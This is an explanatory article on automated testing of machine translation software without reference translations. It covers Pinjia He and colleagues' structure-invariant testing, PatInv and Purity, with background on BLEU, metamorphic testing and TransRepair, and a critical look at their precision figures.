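# Pinjia He's machine translation testing: SIT, PatInv and referential transparency

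## Why translation software is hard to test

By 2016, Google Translate had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day. Between 2019 and 2021, Pinjia He, then a researcher at ETH Zurich, published three methods with Clara Meister and Zhendong Su for finding errors in translation software automatically, without a correct translation to compare against. Structure-invariant testing (SIT) checks whether sentences that differ in one word get translations with the same structure. PatInv, whose first author is Shashij Gupta, checks whether sentences with different meanings get different translations. Purity checks whether a phrase keeps roughly the same translation wherever it appears.

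Errors in fluent translations are easy to miss. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a father who used Google Translate to read the ticket rules on the Zurich zoo's German website. According to the English translation, children up to 15 get in free if they show a valid ID. Staff refused his 14-year-old son free entry because the German rules grant it only on the child's birthday, a condition the translation had omitted. The English was fluent and gave no sign that anything was missing. Other errors have had worse consequences. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation service rendered his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

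### Learned parameters and open-ended outputs

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the decisions into the source code as branches, and a tester can look for inputs that make every branch run at least once. A neural machine translation system is a neural network whose output depends on millions of parameters, numbers that training adjusts using example translations. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Testing Untestable Neural Machine Translation* that a few lines of code often define the whole network, so a test suite can run 100% of the code and find nothing wrong. Constraint solvers, which work back from a branch to an input that would trigger it, are also nearly useless here because thousands or millions of non-linear units lie between input and output.

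Researchers had begun to test neural networks by then, but mostly image classifiers and similar systems. A classifier picks one label from a short list, and the label is right or wrong. A sentence has many correct translations and vastly more incorrect ones, and nobody can list either set. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) still gives this as a reason the software is hard to test. Test material is also scarce. He, Meister and Su note in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) that developers have already used most existing parallel corpora (collections of sentences paired with human translations) to train the systems.

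### Scoring against reference translations

In practice, developers held back some sentence pairs, translated the source sentences, and scored the output for similarity to the human version, called the reference translation. The system passed if the score was above a threshold. The most common score is BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which measures how many word sequences, usually of one to four words, the output shares with the reference. It runs from 0 to 100.

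The zoo sentence gives an idea of how forgiving this is. The faulty English has 20 words and the correct English has 23, the difference being "on their birthday". All 20 single words of the faulty version occur in the correct one, as do all 19 two-word sequences, 17 of the 18 three-word sequences and 15 of the 17 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those four shares and multiplies it by a penalty for being too short:

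BLEU = e^(1 − 23/20) × (20/20 × 19/19 × 17/18 × 15/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86 × 0.96 ≈ 0.82

So a translation that gets the rule wrong scores about 82 out of 100, far above what good systems average over a test set, and would pass any plausible threshold.

BLEU can also score a good translation too low when the sentence is short. Sun and Zhou (2018), in *Metamorphic testing for machine translations*, call BLEU unreliable on short sentences, which they say now prevail on the internet. One reason may be that the formula multiplies the four shares, so the whole product is zero if any share is zero. For example, "She left work early" scores zero against the reference "She left the office early", unless the developer smooths the counts.

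BLEU also needs a reference translation, so a person has to translate every new test sentence. The sentences that users type into a live service have no reference.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

In software testing, an oracle is a mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. The oracle problem, the difficulty of making that decision automatically, is much older than neural translation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around it in *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers throw away tests that reveal no error, and suggested deriving new tests from those and checking the results against each other.

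The sine function is a standard example, also used in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018). Suppose a program computes sines and the tester has no table of correct values. The tester does know that sin x = sin(π − x) for every x, so they run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2, about 1.94. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, even though the tester doesn't know which one or what the correct value is. If the outputs agree, both could still be wrong. A program that returned 0.5 for every input would pass every test of this kind, and so would one that computed 2 sin x.

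The equation is a metamorphic relation. In general, such a relation is a property R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) that must hold between two or more inputs and the outputs of the correct function f. Metamorphic testing replaces f with the actual program and checks whether R still holds. A correct program must satisfy these relations, but a program can satisfy them and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues add that even a complete set of them might not amount to an oracle.

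Unlike the sine identity, which is a theorem, the expectation that similar sentences have similar translations can fail even when the translations are correct. For example, "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" are both fine but differ in structure. A violated relation therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least one of the translations is wrong. Testers set a distance threshold, which is how far two translations may differ before the tool reports them, and a person reads the reports.

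Suppose a tester replaces "zoo" with "museum" in the German sentence, and the translator drops the birthday from both versions. The two outputs then match, so a test that looks for differences reports no error. Passing the test is no evidence that either translation is right, so the number of errors such a method finds is only a lower bound on the number that exist.

### Attempts before 2019

Other researchers tried metamorphic testing on translators before Pinjia He did. *A Monte Carlo Method for Metamorphic Testing of Machine Translation Services* (Pesu, Zhen and colleagues, 2018) combined it with random sampling to assess Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Youdao Translate. In the same year, Sun and Zhou presented MT4MT and ran it on English-to-Chinese translations by Google and Microsoft, without a human assessor or reference translation.

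MT4MT uses a similar idea to SIT. According to He and colleagues, it swaps a person's name or a brand name in a sentence such as "Tom likes Nike" and checks whether more than one word of the translation changes. They object that it works only on simple subject-verb-object sentences and offers no general technique for producing variants of longer ones. They left it out of their evaluation because, they argue, it could not have found any error in the news sentences they used. They did not test this claim, but it is believable for sentences that average 19 words.

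In a 2018 study, Zheng, He and their colleagues checked each translation against its own source sentence instead of comparing related inputs. Most of the team worked at Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, and they wanted to catch bad translations while real users were making requests. Their method relied on the principle that each word or phrase in the source should generally have a counterpart in the translation, and vice versa.

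For this they built a dictionary from 16 million sentence pairs, using a technique borrowed from product recommendation. Each word gets a row of ones and zeros recording which sentence pairs it occurs in, and two words count as translations of each other when their rows have high cosine similarity. If "I" occurs in the first three of four pairs and 我 occurs in the same three, the similarity is 1. The program keeps the ten best candidates for every source word.

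If none of a source word's candidate translations appears in the output, content may be missing. Words like "the" and "to" often have no counterpart even in good translations, so the program ignores any word that looks untranslated too often in the training data. To find repeated content, it compares how often a word occurs in the output with the number of source words that could have produced it. In one case, "can never be changed" appeared once in the English source, but its Chinese translation appeared four times in the output.

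The team labelled 1,000 translations by hand to see how well this worked. For missing content, precision (the share of reports that contain a real error) ranged from 30% to 52% across four datasets, and recall (the share of hand-labelled errors that the program reported) from 40% to 69%. Looking words up in an ordinary dictionary found nearly all the errors, but its precision was only 12% to 28%, so most of its reports were false alarms. The results for repeated content look better, with recall of at least 75%, but the 1,000 translations contained only 18 such errors.

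WeChat deployed the system on about 12 million translation tasks a day. Over the next six months, the share of English-to-Chinese translations with missing or repeated content fell from 18.6% to 4.1%. These figures almost certainly come from the detector's own flags, since nobody could label that much traffic by hand, and they don't separate the tool's effect from that of any other improvements the developers made in those months. Still, the drop is decent evidence that testing without reference translations is useful in practice.

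The approach checks only for missing and repeated words, so it misses translations that translate every source word exactly once but still get the meaning wrong.

### Parses and masked language models

A program needs some representation of a sentence's structure to catch errors of meaning and grammar. Pinjia He's methods get these representations from existing language-processing tools. One sentence from the SIT paper, "We went to the movies on Friday," is enough to explain them.

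A constituency parse is a tree that divides a sentence into nested phrases. Here the top level splits into a noun phrase, "we", and a verb phrase, "went to the movies on Friday". The verb phrase contains two prepositional phrases, "to the movies" and "on Friday", each with its own noun phrase.

A dependency parse instead links single words and labels each link. "We" is the subject of "went", "movies" and "Friday" modify "went", and "to" and "on" attach to the nouns that follow them.

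If "on Friday" moves to the front of the sentence, a character-by-character comparison shows a large change, although the meaning is the same. The dependency links and the number of phrases of each type do not change. A parse is therefore a better basis than the raw text for comparing translations, at least when the parser gets the sentence right.

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words around it. If "movies" is hidden, a good model will predict words like "beach" or "park", which yield new sentences that are still natural English. The model in He's work is BERT, which Google trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. An older technique is to pick replacements from a list of words with similar meanings, but this ignores context. Replacing "fork" with "plate", for example, would turn "he came to a fork in the road" into nonsense.

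### The test sentences and the five error types

All three papers use the same English sentences. In 2019 He and colleagues collected the ten latest CNN articles on politics and the ten latest on business, removed sentences of more than 35 words, and drew 100 at random from each group. The politics sentences average 19.2 words and the business sentences 19.5. The SIT and Purity papers test translation into Chinese. The 2020 PatInv paper, *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* by Gupta, He and colleagues, tests translation into both Chinese and Hindi.

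He and colleagues judged whether each report contained a real error. For PatInv and Purity, two of them reviewed the reports separately and then settled on a verdict. It makes sense to use people who know the languages, but these people had also built the tools. The test set was also narrow, with 200 sentences of American news prose. Although the papers shared these sentences, their counts are not directly comparable, because Google and Microsoft kept updating their translators between studies. When He and colleagues re-ran SIT for the Purity paper, they got different precision figures from those of the year before.

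The SIT paper sorts the errors into five types, and the Purity paper keeps the same definitions. The fourth column below gives the meaning of the Chinese output in English.

| Error type | What goes wrong | English source | Meaning of the translation | Translator | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-translation | Part of the source is missing | "lying to Congress" | "lying" | Bing | He and colleagues, 2019 |
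| Over-translation | Content appears more often than in the source, or has no basis in it | "was an honor", once | "was an honor", twice | Google | He and colleagues, 2020 |
| Word or phrase mistranslation | A word or phrase gets the wrong meaning | "the General Motors plant" | "the General Motors company" | Bing | He and colleagues, 2020 |
| Incorrect modification | A modifier attaches to the wrong element | "prisoners of privilege" | "prisoners' privilege" | Google | He and colleagues, 2019 |
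| Unclear logic | The words are right but the relation between them is wrong | "approval on two separate occasions" | "approve two separate occasions" | Bing | He and colleagues, 2020 |

The WeChat detector targets only under-translation and over-translation. The error types also overlap. Google translated a sentence about investigators who "were right" that an airplane was safe into Chinese as one in which they only thought it was safe. He and colleagues count this as over-translation because it adds "thought", and as under-translation because it omits "were right". Since one translation can appear under several types, the counts by type add up to more than the number of erroneous translations.

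## Structure-invariant testing, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and it was also correct with "cute" in place of "smart". But with "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall." Pinjia He and colleagues use these sentences to introduce SIT. The first two translations have the same grammatical structure and the third has a different one, so a program that compares structures can detect the error without a reference translation.

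### How SIT generates and compares sentences

The tool hides one noun or adjective in the original sentence, and BERT predicts words for the gap. The tool keeps the most likely predictions that are the same part of speech as the hidden word, and each one gives a modified sentence. It repeats this for every other noun and adjective in the sentence, but doesn't replace verbs or any other words because doing so more often produces bad English. Gupta and colleagues re-ran SIT on the 200 CNN sentences and counted 4,025 sentences in total, or about 20 for each original.

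The second step is to translate all of these, which takes up nearly all the running time. For 100 original sentences on Google, the dependency version of SIT took 1,488 seconds, including 1,417 spent sending sentences to Google's servers and waiting for the results.

In the third step, a parser works out the structure of each Chinese translation, and in the fourth the tool measures how far each modified sentence's translation is from the original's. For dependency parses, it counts how often each type of relation occurs in the two translations, takes the absolute difference for each type, and adds up the differences:

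d(T, T′) = Σᵣ |nᵣ(T) − nᵣ(T′)|

T is the translation of the original sentence, T′ is the translation of a modified one, and nᵣ(T) is the number of relations of type r in T. The table below shows the calculation for the "smart" and "tall" sentences, using invented counts. A real parser would distinguish more relation types.

| Relation type (invented counts) | "smart" translation | "tall" translation | Absolute difference |
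|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Preposition attached to a noun | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Noun modifying a verb | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clause joined to another clause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance | | | 5 |

The tool discards every modified sentence whose distance is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 4, which He and colleagues recommend for finding as many errors as possible, the "tall" sentence would stay in. If several modified sentences remain, the tool ranks them by distance and reports the k farthest along with the original sentence and all the translations. Together these form one issue, and each original sentence can produce at most one. The original is included because its translation may be the faulty one. It also shows the developer which word change triggered the error, much as programmers look for the smallest change in an input that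 makes a program crash.

He and colleagues built two other versions for comparison. One compares constituency parses by adding up the differences in the number of phrases of each type. The other ignores structure and uses the Levenshtein distance between the raw translations, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

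Counting relations is fast, but it discards a lot of information. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same relations in the same numbers, so their distance is zero. SIT also misses a wrong word in an otherwise sound sentence. For instance, in "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie", Google translated "affecting" with a Chinese word that means "influence" instead of one that means "moving". According to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, SIT can replace "scene" with "moment", but the two translations have the same structure, so it reports nothing. In *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023) attribute 53% of the violations that SIT missed in Google's English-to-Chinese translations to the fact that SIT compares only structure.

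### Results on Google and Bing

He and colleagues read every issue that SIT reported and calculated what they call top-k accuracy. An issue counts as correct if there is an error in the original's translation or in at least one of the k modified sentences' translations. With I as the set of reported issues, and buggy(i, k) equal to 1 for a correct issue and 0 otherwise, the formula is:

Accuracy_k = (1/|I|) × Σ buggy(i, k), summed over all issues i in I

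This is a form of precision. The table gives the results, with the number of correct issues in brackets.

| What the tool compares | Google, top-1 | Google, top-3 | Bing, top-1 | Bing, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 55.0% (55) | 66.0% (66) | 58.8% (60) | 71.5% (73) |
| Constituency parses | 61.3% (62) | 68.3% (69) | 67.0% (67) | 74.0% (74) |
| Dependency parses | 69.5% (64) | 73.9% (68) | 70.0% (70) | 78.0% (78) |

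These percentages imply that every version reported between 92 and 102 issues, or about one for every two originals. Parsing seems to help. On Google, false alarms fell from 45 with raw text to 28 with dependency parses, while correct issues rose from 55 to 64. The advantage of dependency parses over constituency parses is less clear, since the difference on Bing is only three issues and could easily be luck.

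Top-3 accuracy cannot be lower than top-1 accuracy, because a report with more translations has more chances to contain an error. He and colleagues argue that the extra reading takes little effort when the source sentences differ by one word. That seems right for the English sentences, but the reader still has to check three Chinese translations that may differ a lot.

SIT also found errors that translating the CNN articles alone would not have revealed. In the issues reported for Google, the translations of the original sentences contained 55 errors, and those of the three farthest modified sentences contained 79 more that were not in the original's translation. For Bing the numbers were 60 and 66. Google correctly translated the original sentence "But even so, they remain bastions of privilege", but when BERT replaced "bastions" with "prisoners", the Chinese translation said "prisoners'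 privilege". He and colleagues suspect that the network's training data contained many phrases of the form "A of B" in which A modifies B, and that the network applied the same pattern here. Across all the reports, mistranslated words and phrases were the most common type of error.

Developers can raise the threshold to get fewer but more accurate reports. On Bing, top-1 accuracy was about 70% at a threshold of 4 and 86% at 15. He and colleagues recommend a low threshold for intensive testing before a release. A high threshold suits a tool that runs continuously on sentences from the web, since there are always more sentences to try and a missed error matters less.

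### Where the false alarms come from

About 30% of the dependency version's reports contained no translation error. Pinjia He and colleagues give three causes but do not say how many of the false alarms each one accounts for.

BERT sometimes produces odd sentences. In one sentence, for example, it changed "on the way" to "on the fact". The Chinese translation of the new sentence naturally has a different structure from that of the original, and it is hard to say what a correct translation would be.

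The parser also makes mistakes. If it misreads one of two translations that have the same structure, the tool measures a difference that isn't there. In the 2020 paper on Purity, He and colleagues re-ran SIT and found its precision was between 63% and 71%, lower than Purity's. They blame odd sentences and parser mistakes for the gap.

The remaining cause of false alarms is that correct translations can differ in structure. Better language models and parsers would reduce the other false alarms but not these, because the metamorphic relation itself fails. Ranking the modified sentences by distance helps only to the extent that real errors change the structure more than harmless rewording does. Xie and colleagues attribute 48% of SIT's false alarms on Google to its comparing whole sentences, when it should compare the translations of the unchanged words.

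### The missing base rate

If a translator gets 60% of news sentences wrong, a program that reports sentences at random will, on average, have an error in 60% of its reports. If it adds a modified sentence to each report, its top-1 accuracy will probably be higher, because the second translation may be wrong when the first is right. So a top-1 accuracy of 70% could be good or worthless, depending on how often the translator mistranslates sentences that the tool does not report.

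He and colleagues do not give that error rate. For Google, the dependency version reported 92 of the 200 original sentences, so they would have had to check the translations of the other 108. That is fewer translations than they had already read for the reported issues, so the omission is a pity.

Most of the correct issues may have counted as correct even without errors in the translations of the modified sentences. If the 55 errors in Google's translations of the original sentences were in 55 different sentences, this would be true of 55 of the 64 correct issues. For Bing, it would be true of 60 of 70.

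*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* allows a rough estimate of the missing rate. It re-ran SIT on the same 200 sentences with later versions of both translators, and twenty graduate students judged the reports without knowing which tool had produced them. The study's counts and recall figures imply that Google and Bing each mistranslated about 80% of the original sentences. SIT's precision on these sentences was 79% for Google (81 of 103 reports) and 80% for Bing (76 of 95). Selecting sentences at random would have found faulty translations about as often.

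This doesn't establish the base rate in 2019. The students probably applied a stricter standard than He and colleagues, since the translators are unlikely to have become worse. But the students used the same standard for both numbers, and in that comparison SIT shows no advantage over random inspection.

The best evidence in SIT's favour is that raising the distance threshold increased accuracy on Bing by about 16 points. If distance were unrelated to errors, accuracy would have stayed roughly the same. Sentence length may explain some of the rise. The distance is a plain sum, not adjusted for length, so longer sentences can reach higher values, and they also give the translator more chances to make a mistake. Comparing sentences of similar length would show how much of the effect remains. It seems likely that a large change in structure does indicate an error, but that a small one is little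 better than a coin toss at predicting whether a report contains one.

SIT also finds errors that occur only in modified sentences, but the evidence for these has the same gap. On Google, the farthest modified sentence in each issue yielded 45 such errors across 92 issues. He and colleagues did not count the errors in the modified sentences that SIT left out, so the benefit of ranking them by distance is unknown. BERT's replacements might have exposed nearly as many new errors without any parsing.

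### Repairing translators with the reported errors

The quickest way to fix a translation error is to store the correct translation and return it whenever the same sentence comes up, but this doesn't correct errors in other sentences. For all three methods, He and his co-authors therefore tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing network a little further on a small set of new examples. Google's and Microsoft's networks are not public, so the team trained its own.

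The researchers followed much the same procedure each time. They ran the tool on their own translator, corrected the erroneous translations by hand, fine-tuned the translator on the corrections, and had it translate the same sentences again. The translator for SIT was a small recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. For PatInv and Purity, it was a transformer, which had by then become the standard design.

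| | SIT | PatInv | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs in the original training | 2 million | about 20 million | about 20 million |
| Test sentences | 40 short benchmark sentences | 100 CNN politics sentences | 80 CNN entertainment sentences |
| Erroneous translations found | 105 | 26 | 42 |
| Passes over the corrections | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct after fine-tuning | 105 | 26 | 40 |
| BLEU on other text | Up 0.13 | Unchanged | Within normal variation |

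SIT could find 105 errors with 40 original sentences because most of the sentences it tests are modified versions of them. Fine-tuning for PatInv took Gupta and colleagues less than ten minutes. He and colleagues attribute Purity's two failures to a parsing mistake and to the phrase "one for Best Director", which is hard to translate without knowing what "one" refers to.

These repair rates are much less impressive than they look, because the networks had just trained on the sentences used to test them. A neural network can memorise a hundred sentences without getting better at translating others, and only the BLEU scores measure how well the networks translate other text.

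For PatInv, Gupta and colleagues measured BLEU on a held-out test set. The other two checks were less independent. In the SIT experiment, He and colleagues took the score from the validation set they had already used to choose the best version of the network. In the Purity experiment, they took it from the set they used to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

Still, all three results suggest that the corrections did no serious harm. That was a risk, because training on a few unusual examples can make a network worse at everything else. SIT's gain of 0.13 on a 100-point scale could easily be chance, though He and colleagues take it as a sign that the translation of other sentences improved to some degree.

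A better test would have run each tool on new sentences of the same kind before and after fine-tuning and compared the number of errors. It would also have helped to fine-tune a second copy of the network on an equal number of randomly chosen sentences with correct translations. Without that comparison, we can't know whether the mistranslated sentences these tools find are better training material than other sentences translated by hand.

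## PatInv and referential transparency, 2020 to 2021

PatInv, which Gupta and colleagues published in November 2020, reports two similar sentences when their translations are identical, whereas SIT reports them when the translations differ too much. PatInv's metamorphic relation is that sentences with different meanings should not share a translation. For example, one sentence begins "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing", and replacing "emerged" with "died" did not change its Chinese translation. The translation still said that the South has become a hub, which is roughly the opposite of what the modified sentence means.

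SIT cannot report this pair. Identical translations have identical parses, so the distance between the parses is zero and cannot exceed the threshold.

PatInv can also catch words that the translator leaves out. In the zoo example, a tester could replace "birthday" with "name day" in the German sentence. If the translator dropped the condition again, the two English translations would match, and PatInv would report them.

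### How PatInv makes its test sentences

The main version of PatInv replaces one word at a time with BERT's predictions, as SIT does. It replaces verbs, adverbs and possessive pronouns as well as nouns and adjectives, but skips very common words such as "has" and "were". The 200 CNN sentences and their variants came to 31,766 sentences in total.

Many of the modified sentences are useless as tests. "Good talk" and "nice talk" should have the same translation, so the tool looks up each replacement in two online dictionaries and discards synonyms. It also discards words that name a type of the original thing, such as "hatchback" for "car", and words that share a stem with the original. It then parses both English sentences and keeps the modified one only if the two trees differ just in the replaced word. This removes ungrammatical sentences, such as those where "around" replaced "completely".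 About 24,200 sentences remained.

An optional filter uses a neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn each whole sentence into a list of numbers, then discards pairs whose cosine similarity is above a chosen limit. The filter is slow, taking about 27 seconds per pair in Gupta and colleagues' implementation.

The other version of PatInv removes a word or phrase. A constituency parser finds the noun, verb, prepositional and adverb phrases, and PatInv deletes them one at a time. It deletes only text longer than six characters, because removing short words often doesn't change the meaning.

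Finally, PatInv translates the original and modified sentences and reports the pair if the two translations are identical. Unlike SIT, it needs no parser for the target language, which made it easier to test Hindi as well as Chinese. But a pair passes if its translations differ by even one character. Xie and colleagues give an example in which "holiday" replaced "pandemic" and Bing translated the unchanged word "policies" as insurance policies in one sentence and government policies in the other. PatInv does not report this pair, because the translations differ.

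### What PatInv found

Without the optional filter, word replacement produced 799 issues, 452 of them correct (56.6% precision). Phrase removal added only 92 issues, 54 of them correct.

Some false alarms came from words that were near-synonyms in context. Cyber threats "aimed at" and "posed at" the heart of democracy, for example, mean much the same. Others came from bad English, such as "They leaves out that the pilots were not trained". In one removal test, the tool deleted "months" from "Three months later", and the translator put the word back in its output.

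The similarity filter should remove the near-synonyms. The table shows its effect on the Chinese issues from word replacement, totaled across both translators and both sets of CNN sentences.

| Highest similarity allowed | Issues | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 641 | 365 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 371 | 240 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 143 | 89 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 69 | 49 | 71% |

The gain in precision is modest and uneven, partly because the filter does nothing about bad grammar. Gupta and colleagues reached 100% precision with a low enough limit, but only 28 correct issues remained across both languages. They tried different limits on issues they had already labelled, which makes it fairly easy to find one that excludes every false alarm. The 100% is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would work on new sentences.

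The 56.6% precision, however, means more than a similar figure for SIT would. For SIT, an unrelated error in either translation was enough for an issue to count as correct. For word replacement, Gupta and colleagues accepted an issue only if the modified sentence was sound English and differed in meaning from the original, in which case a single translation can hardly be right for both. The precision therefore doesn't depend much on how often the translator makes mistakes in general, which was the main problem with SIT's results.

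There are exceptions, because languages draw different distinctions. Hindi uses the same word, "kal", for yesterday and tomorrow, so "yesterday's meeting" and "tomorrow's meeting" can correctly have the same translation.

It is less clear which of the two sentences a translator got wrong. Gupta and colleagues mark the Chinese translation in the "emerged" example as wrong for both, although by their own English gloss it fits the original well. Errors in only the modified sentence also matter less if nobody would write that sentence. In another example, the tool cut "the European Union" to "the Union" in a sentence about tariffs, and the Chinese translation kept "European Union". Gupta and colleagues count this as an error, but many human translators would do the same.

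In total, Gupta and colleagues counted 308 erroneous translations by Google and 223 by Bing. Google looks worse only because of Hindi:

| Target language | Google | Bing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 213 | 218 | 431 |
| Hindi | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 308 | 223 | 531 |

Word replacement found only 27 pairs with a shared Hindi translation on Bing, and 24 of those were false alarms. Bing may have been better at Hindi, but these numbers don't show it, because the test would report no issues for a translator that got every sentence wrong in a slightly different way.

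### Purity: the same phrase in different contexts

Purity keeps a phrase the same and changes the text around it, whereas SIT and PatInv change a word and keep the rest of the sentence. He and his colleagues based Purity on referential transparency, a concept from functional programming. An expression is referentially transparent if replacing it with its value never changes the program's result. The square root of 9 is 3 wherever it appears in a program, but a function that prints the current time gives a different result at each call. By analogy, a referentially transparent input (RTI) is a piece of text that should have a similar translation in different contexts.

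Purity uses noun phrases as RTIs. It parses each English sentence, extracts all the noun phrases, and discards those with more than ten words. It also discards those with fewer than three words that carry meaning, because short phrases are more likely to be ambiguous. The filter can't remove every ambiguity. For example, "two bright young stars" could refer to astronomy or film, and the two meanings need different Chinese words.

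The tool then pairs each phrase with the sentence it came from and with any longer extracted phrase that contains it. One CNN sentence contains "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood", which contains "a movie based on Bad Blood". The tool pairs each phrase with the full sentence and the short phrase with the long one, making three pairs. Bing translated the short phrase correctly, but its Chinese translation of the long one means that Holmes's blood becomes bad based on a movie.

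All this text comes from published articles, so Purity avoids the odd sentences that BERT can produce. Pinjia He and colleagues checked the 335 phrases Purity extracted and judged that 319 should keep a similar translation in different contexts. The other 16 resulted from parser mistakes. Purity did not test 61 of the 200 sentences because they contained no suitable phrase.

### Measuring the distance between phrase and container

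The hard part is finding the phrase's translation inside the longer one. The translator may have moved its words around, and He and colleagues considered existing word-alignment tools too slow and inaccurate. Purity avoids the problem by ignoring word order. It turns each translation into a bag of words (BoW), a list of the words with the number of times each occurs, and calculates:

distance = |BoW(phrase) \ BoW(container)|

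The container is the longer text, and the backslash means removing everything on its left that also occurs on its right. The result is the number of words in the phrase's translation that are missing from the container's translation.

Suppose the container's translation is "we watched two movies and two basketball games" and the phrase's is "two interesting books". The container's translation has "two" twice, enough to match its one use in the phrase's translation, but it lacks "interesting" and "books", so the distance is 2.

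For Chinese, the tool counts characters instead of words. In He and colleagues' main example, Google translated "chummy bilateral talks" correctly on its own but left out "chummy" when it translated a longer phrase about talks with Trump. The Chinese word for "chummy" has two characters, so the distance is again 2.

The extra words in the container ("we", "watched", "movies" and so on) must not add to the distance, since a longer text naturally has more content. But ignoring them also hides over-translation. If "two movies" appeared twice in the container's translation, the distance from "two interesting books" would still be 2.

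He and colleagues reply that the container is often itself a phrase inside something longer, and that the tool counts extra words when it tests the container as a phrase. That doesn't help with whole sentences, which have no container. Only 22 of the 265 erroneous translations that Purity found involved over-translation, compared with 161 that had a mistranslated word or phrase. But over-translation may be rare, since SIT also found little of it.

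### Purity's results

Purity reports a pair when its distance is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0, a single missing character is enough. For Google, 154 of 194 issues were correct (79.3%), and for Bing, 177 of 226 (78.3%). The correct issues revealed 123 different erroneous translations for Google and 142 for Bing, fewer than the number of issues because one bad translation can appear in several pairs. The table combines the results for both translators.

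| Distance threshold | Issues | Correct | Precision | Erroneous translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 331 | 78.8% | 265 |
| 1 | 272 | 221 | 81.3% | 194 |
| 2 | 122 | 115 | 94.3% | 120 |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | 94.5% | 63 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 100% | 18 |

Most of the false alarms at a threshold of 0 came from synonyms. Bing, for example, translated "parts" in "other parts of the world" with two equally good Chinese words that differ in one character. Parser mistakes caused six false alarms. In one, the parser took "foreign makers thanks" from a sentence that continued "to lower manufacturing costs", and Google translated "thanks" as "thank you". One more came from two acceptable Chinese spellings of the name Ruth.

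He and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2 for everyday use. At that setting, though, Purity would not report the missing "chummy", because its distance is 2, which does not exceed the threshold.

Purity's precision has the same base-rate problem as SIT's, because the container is often a whole news sentence and an error anywhere in it makes the reported issue count as correct. But precision rises from 81% to 94% when the distance threshold goes from 1 to 2, which is good evidence that the distance is informative, even if longer phrases account for part of the increase.

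### TransRepair

Both papers compare their tools with SIT and with TransRepair, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (2019). TransRepair also replaces one word at a time and checks that the rest of the translation stays the same. SIT gets its replacements from BERT, while TransRepair uses a fixed list of about 132,000 word pairs that occur in similar contexts, such as "boys" and "girls". TransRepair replaces nouns, adjectives and numbers.

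To compare two translations, the tool finds the stretches where they differ and deletes them one at a time. It then measures the similarity between all the resulting versions and keeps the highest score. This is meant to remove the translation of the replaced word so that only the rest is compared. If the highest score is below a threshold, the tool reports an inconsistency. In one case, both English sentences used "good", but Google's Chinese translation had male students doing "very good" research and female students doing "a lot" of it.

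TransRepair also tries to fix the inconsistencies it finds without retraining the translator. It translates up to 16 variants of the sentence, picks the translation most similar to the others, and swaps the original word back in. This removed 28% of Google Translate's inconsistencies on average. In a manual check of 78 translations from sentence pairs that the repair had changed, 22 were better, 8 were worse and 48 were about the same. Unlike the fine-tuning on corrected translations that He and his co-authors did, this method doesn't need access to the network, so it works on services such as Google Translate.

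Sun and colleagues looked for inconsistent translations rather than wrong ones. They found inconsistencies in 107 of 298 sampled pairs from Google, or 36%. A pair counted if the two translations differed in meaning, tone, or the characters used for a proper name. By that standard, the two spellings of "Ruth" would count as inconsistent, but He and colleagues treated them as a false alarm.

### The head-to-head comparisons

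Sun and colleagues did not release the code for TransRepair, so both papers used a reimplementation based on its description and advice from its main author. With the original similarity limit of 0.9, this version found about a hundredth of the word pairs Sun and colleagues had reported, so both papers used 0.8 instead. The lower limit let in less similar words, which probably reduced precision, and the results may be worse than the original tool's.

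The next table combines the English-to-Chinese results for both translators. Purity's threshold is 0, and PatInv's row includes both of its versions without the optional filter.

| Tool | Issues | Correct | Precision | Erroneous translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatInv | 718 | 411 | 57% | 431 |
| Purity | 420 | 331 | 79% | 265 |
| SIT, re-run | 205 | 135 | 66% | 205 |
| TransRepair, reimplemented | 180 | 113 | 63% | 132 |

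Purity was more precise than SIT on both translators and both topics, and it found more errors. SIT's precision in the re-run ranged from 62.7% to 70.5%. Pinjia He and his colleagues concede that the comparison isn't exact, because the issues the two tools report contain different kinds of text. They did not compare Purity with PatInv because they considered the two concurrent work based on unrelated ideas.

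The tools found mostly different errors. PatInv found 431 erroneous Chinese translations, 395 of which both SIT and TransRepair missed. In the Purity paper's comparison of Purity with SIT and TransRepair, Purity found 265 erroneous translations, 207 of which the other two missed. SIT alone found 155, and TransRepair alone found 88. Both papers conclude that the methods complement each other.

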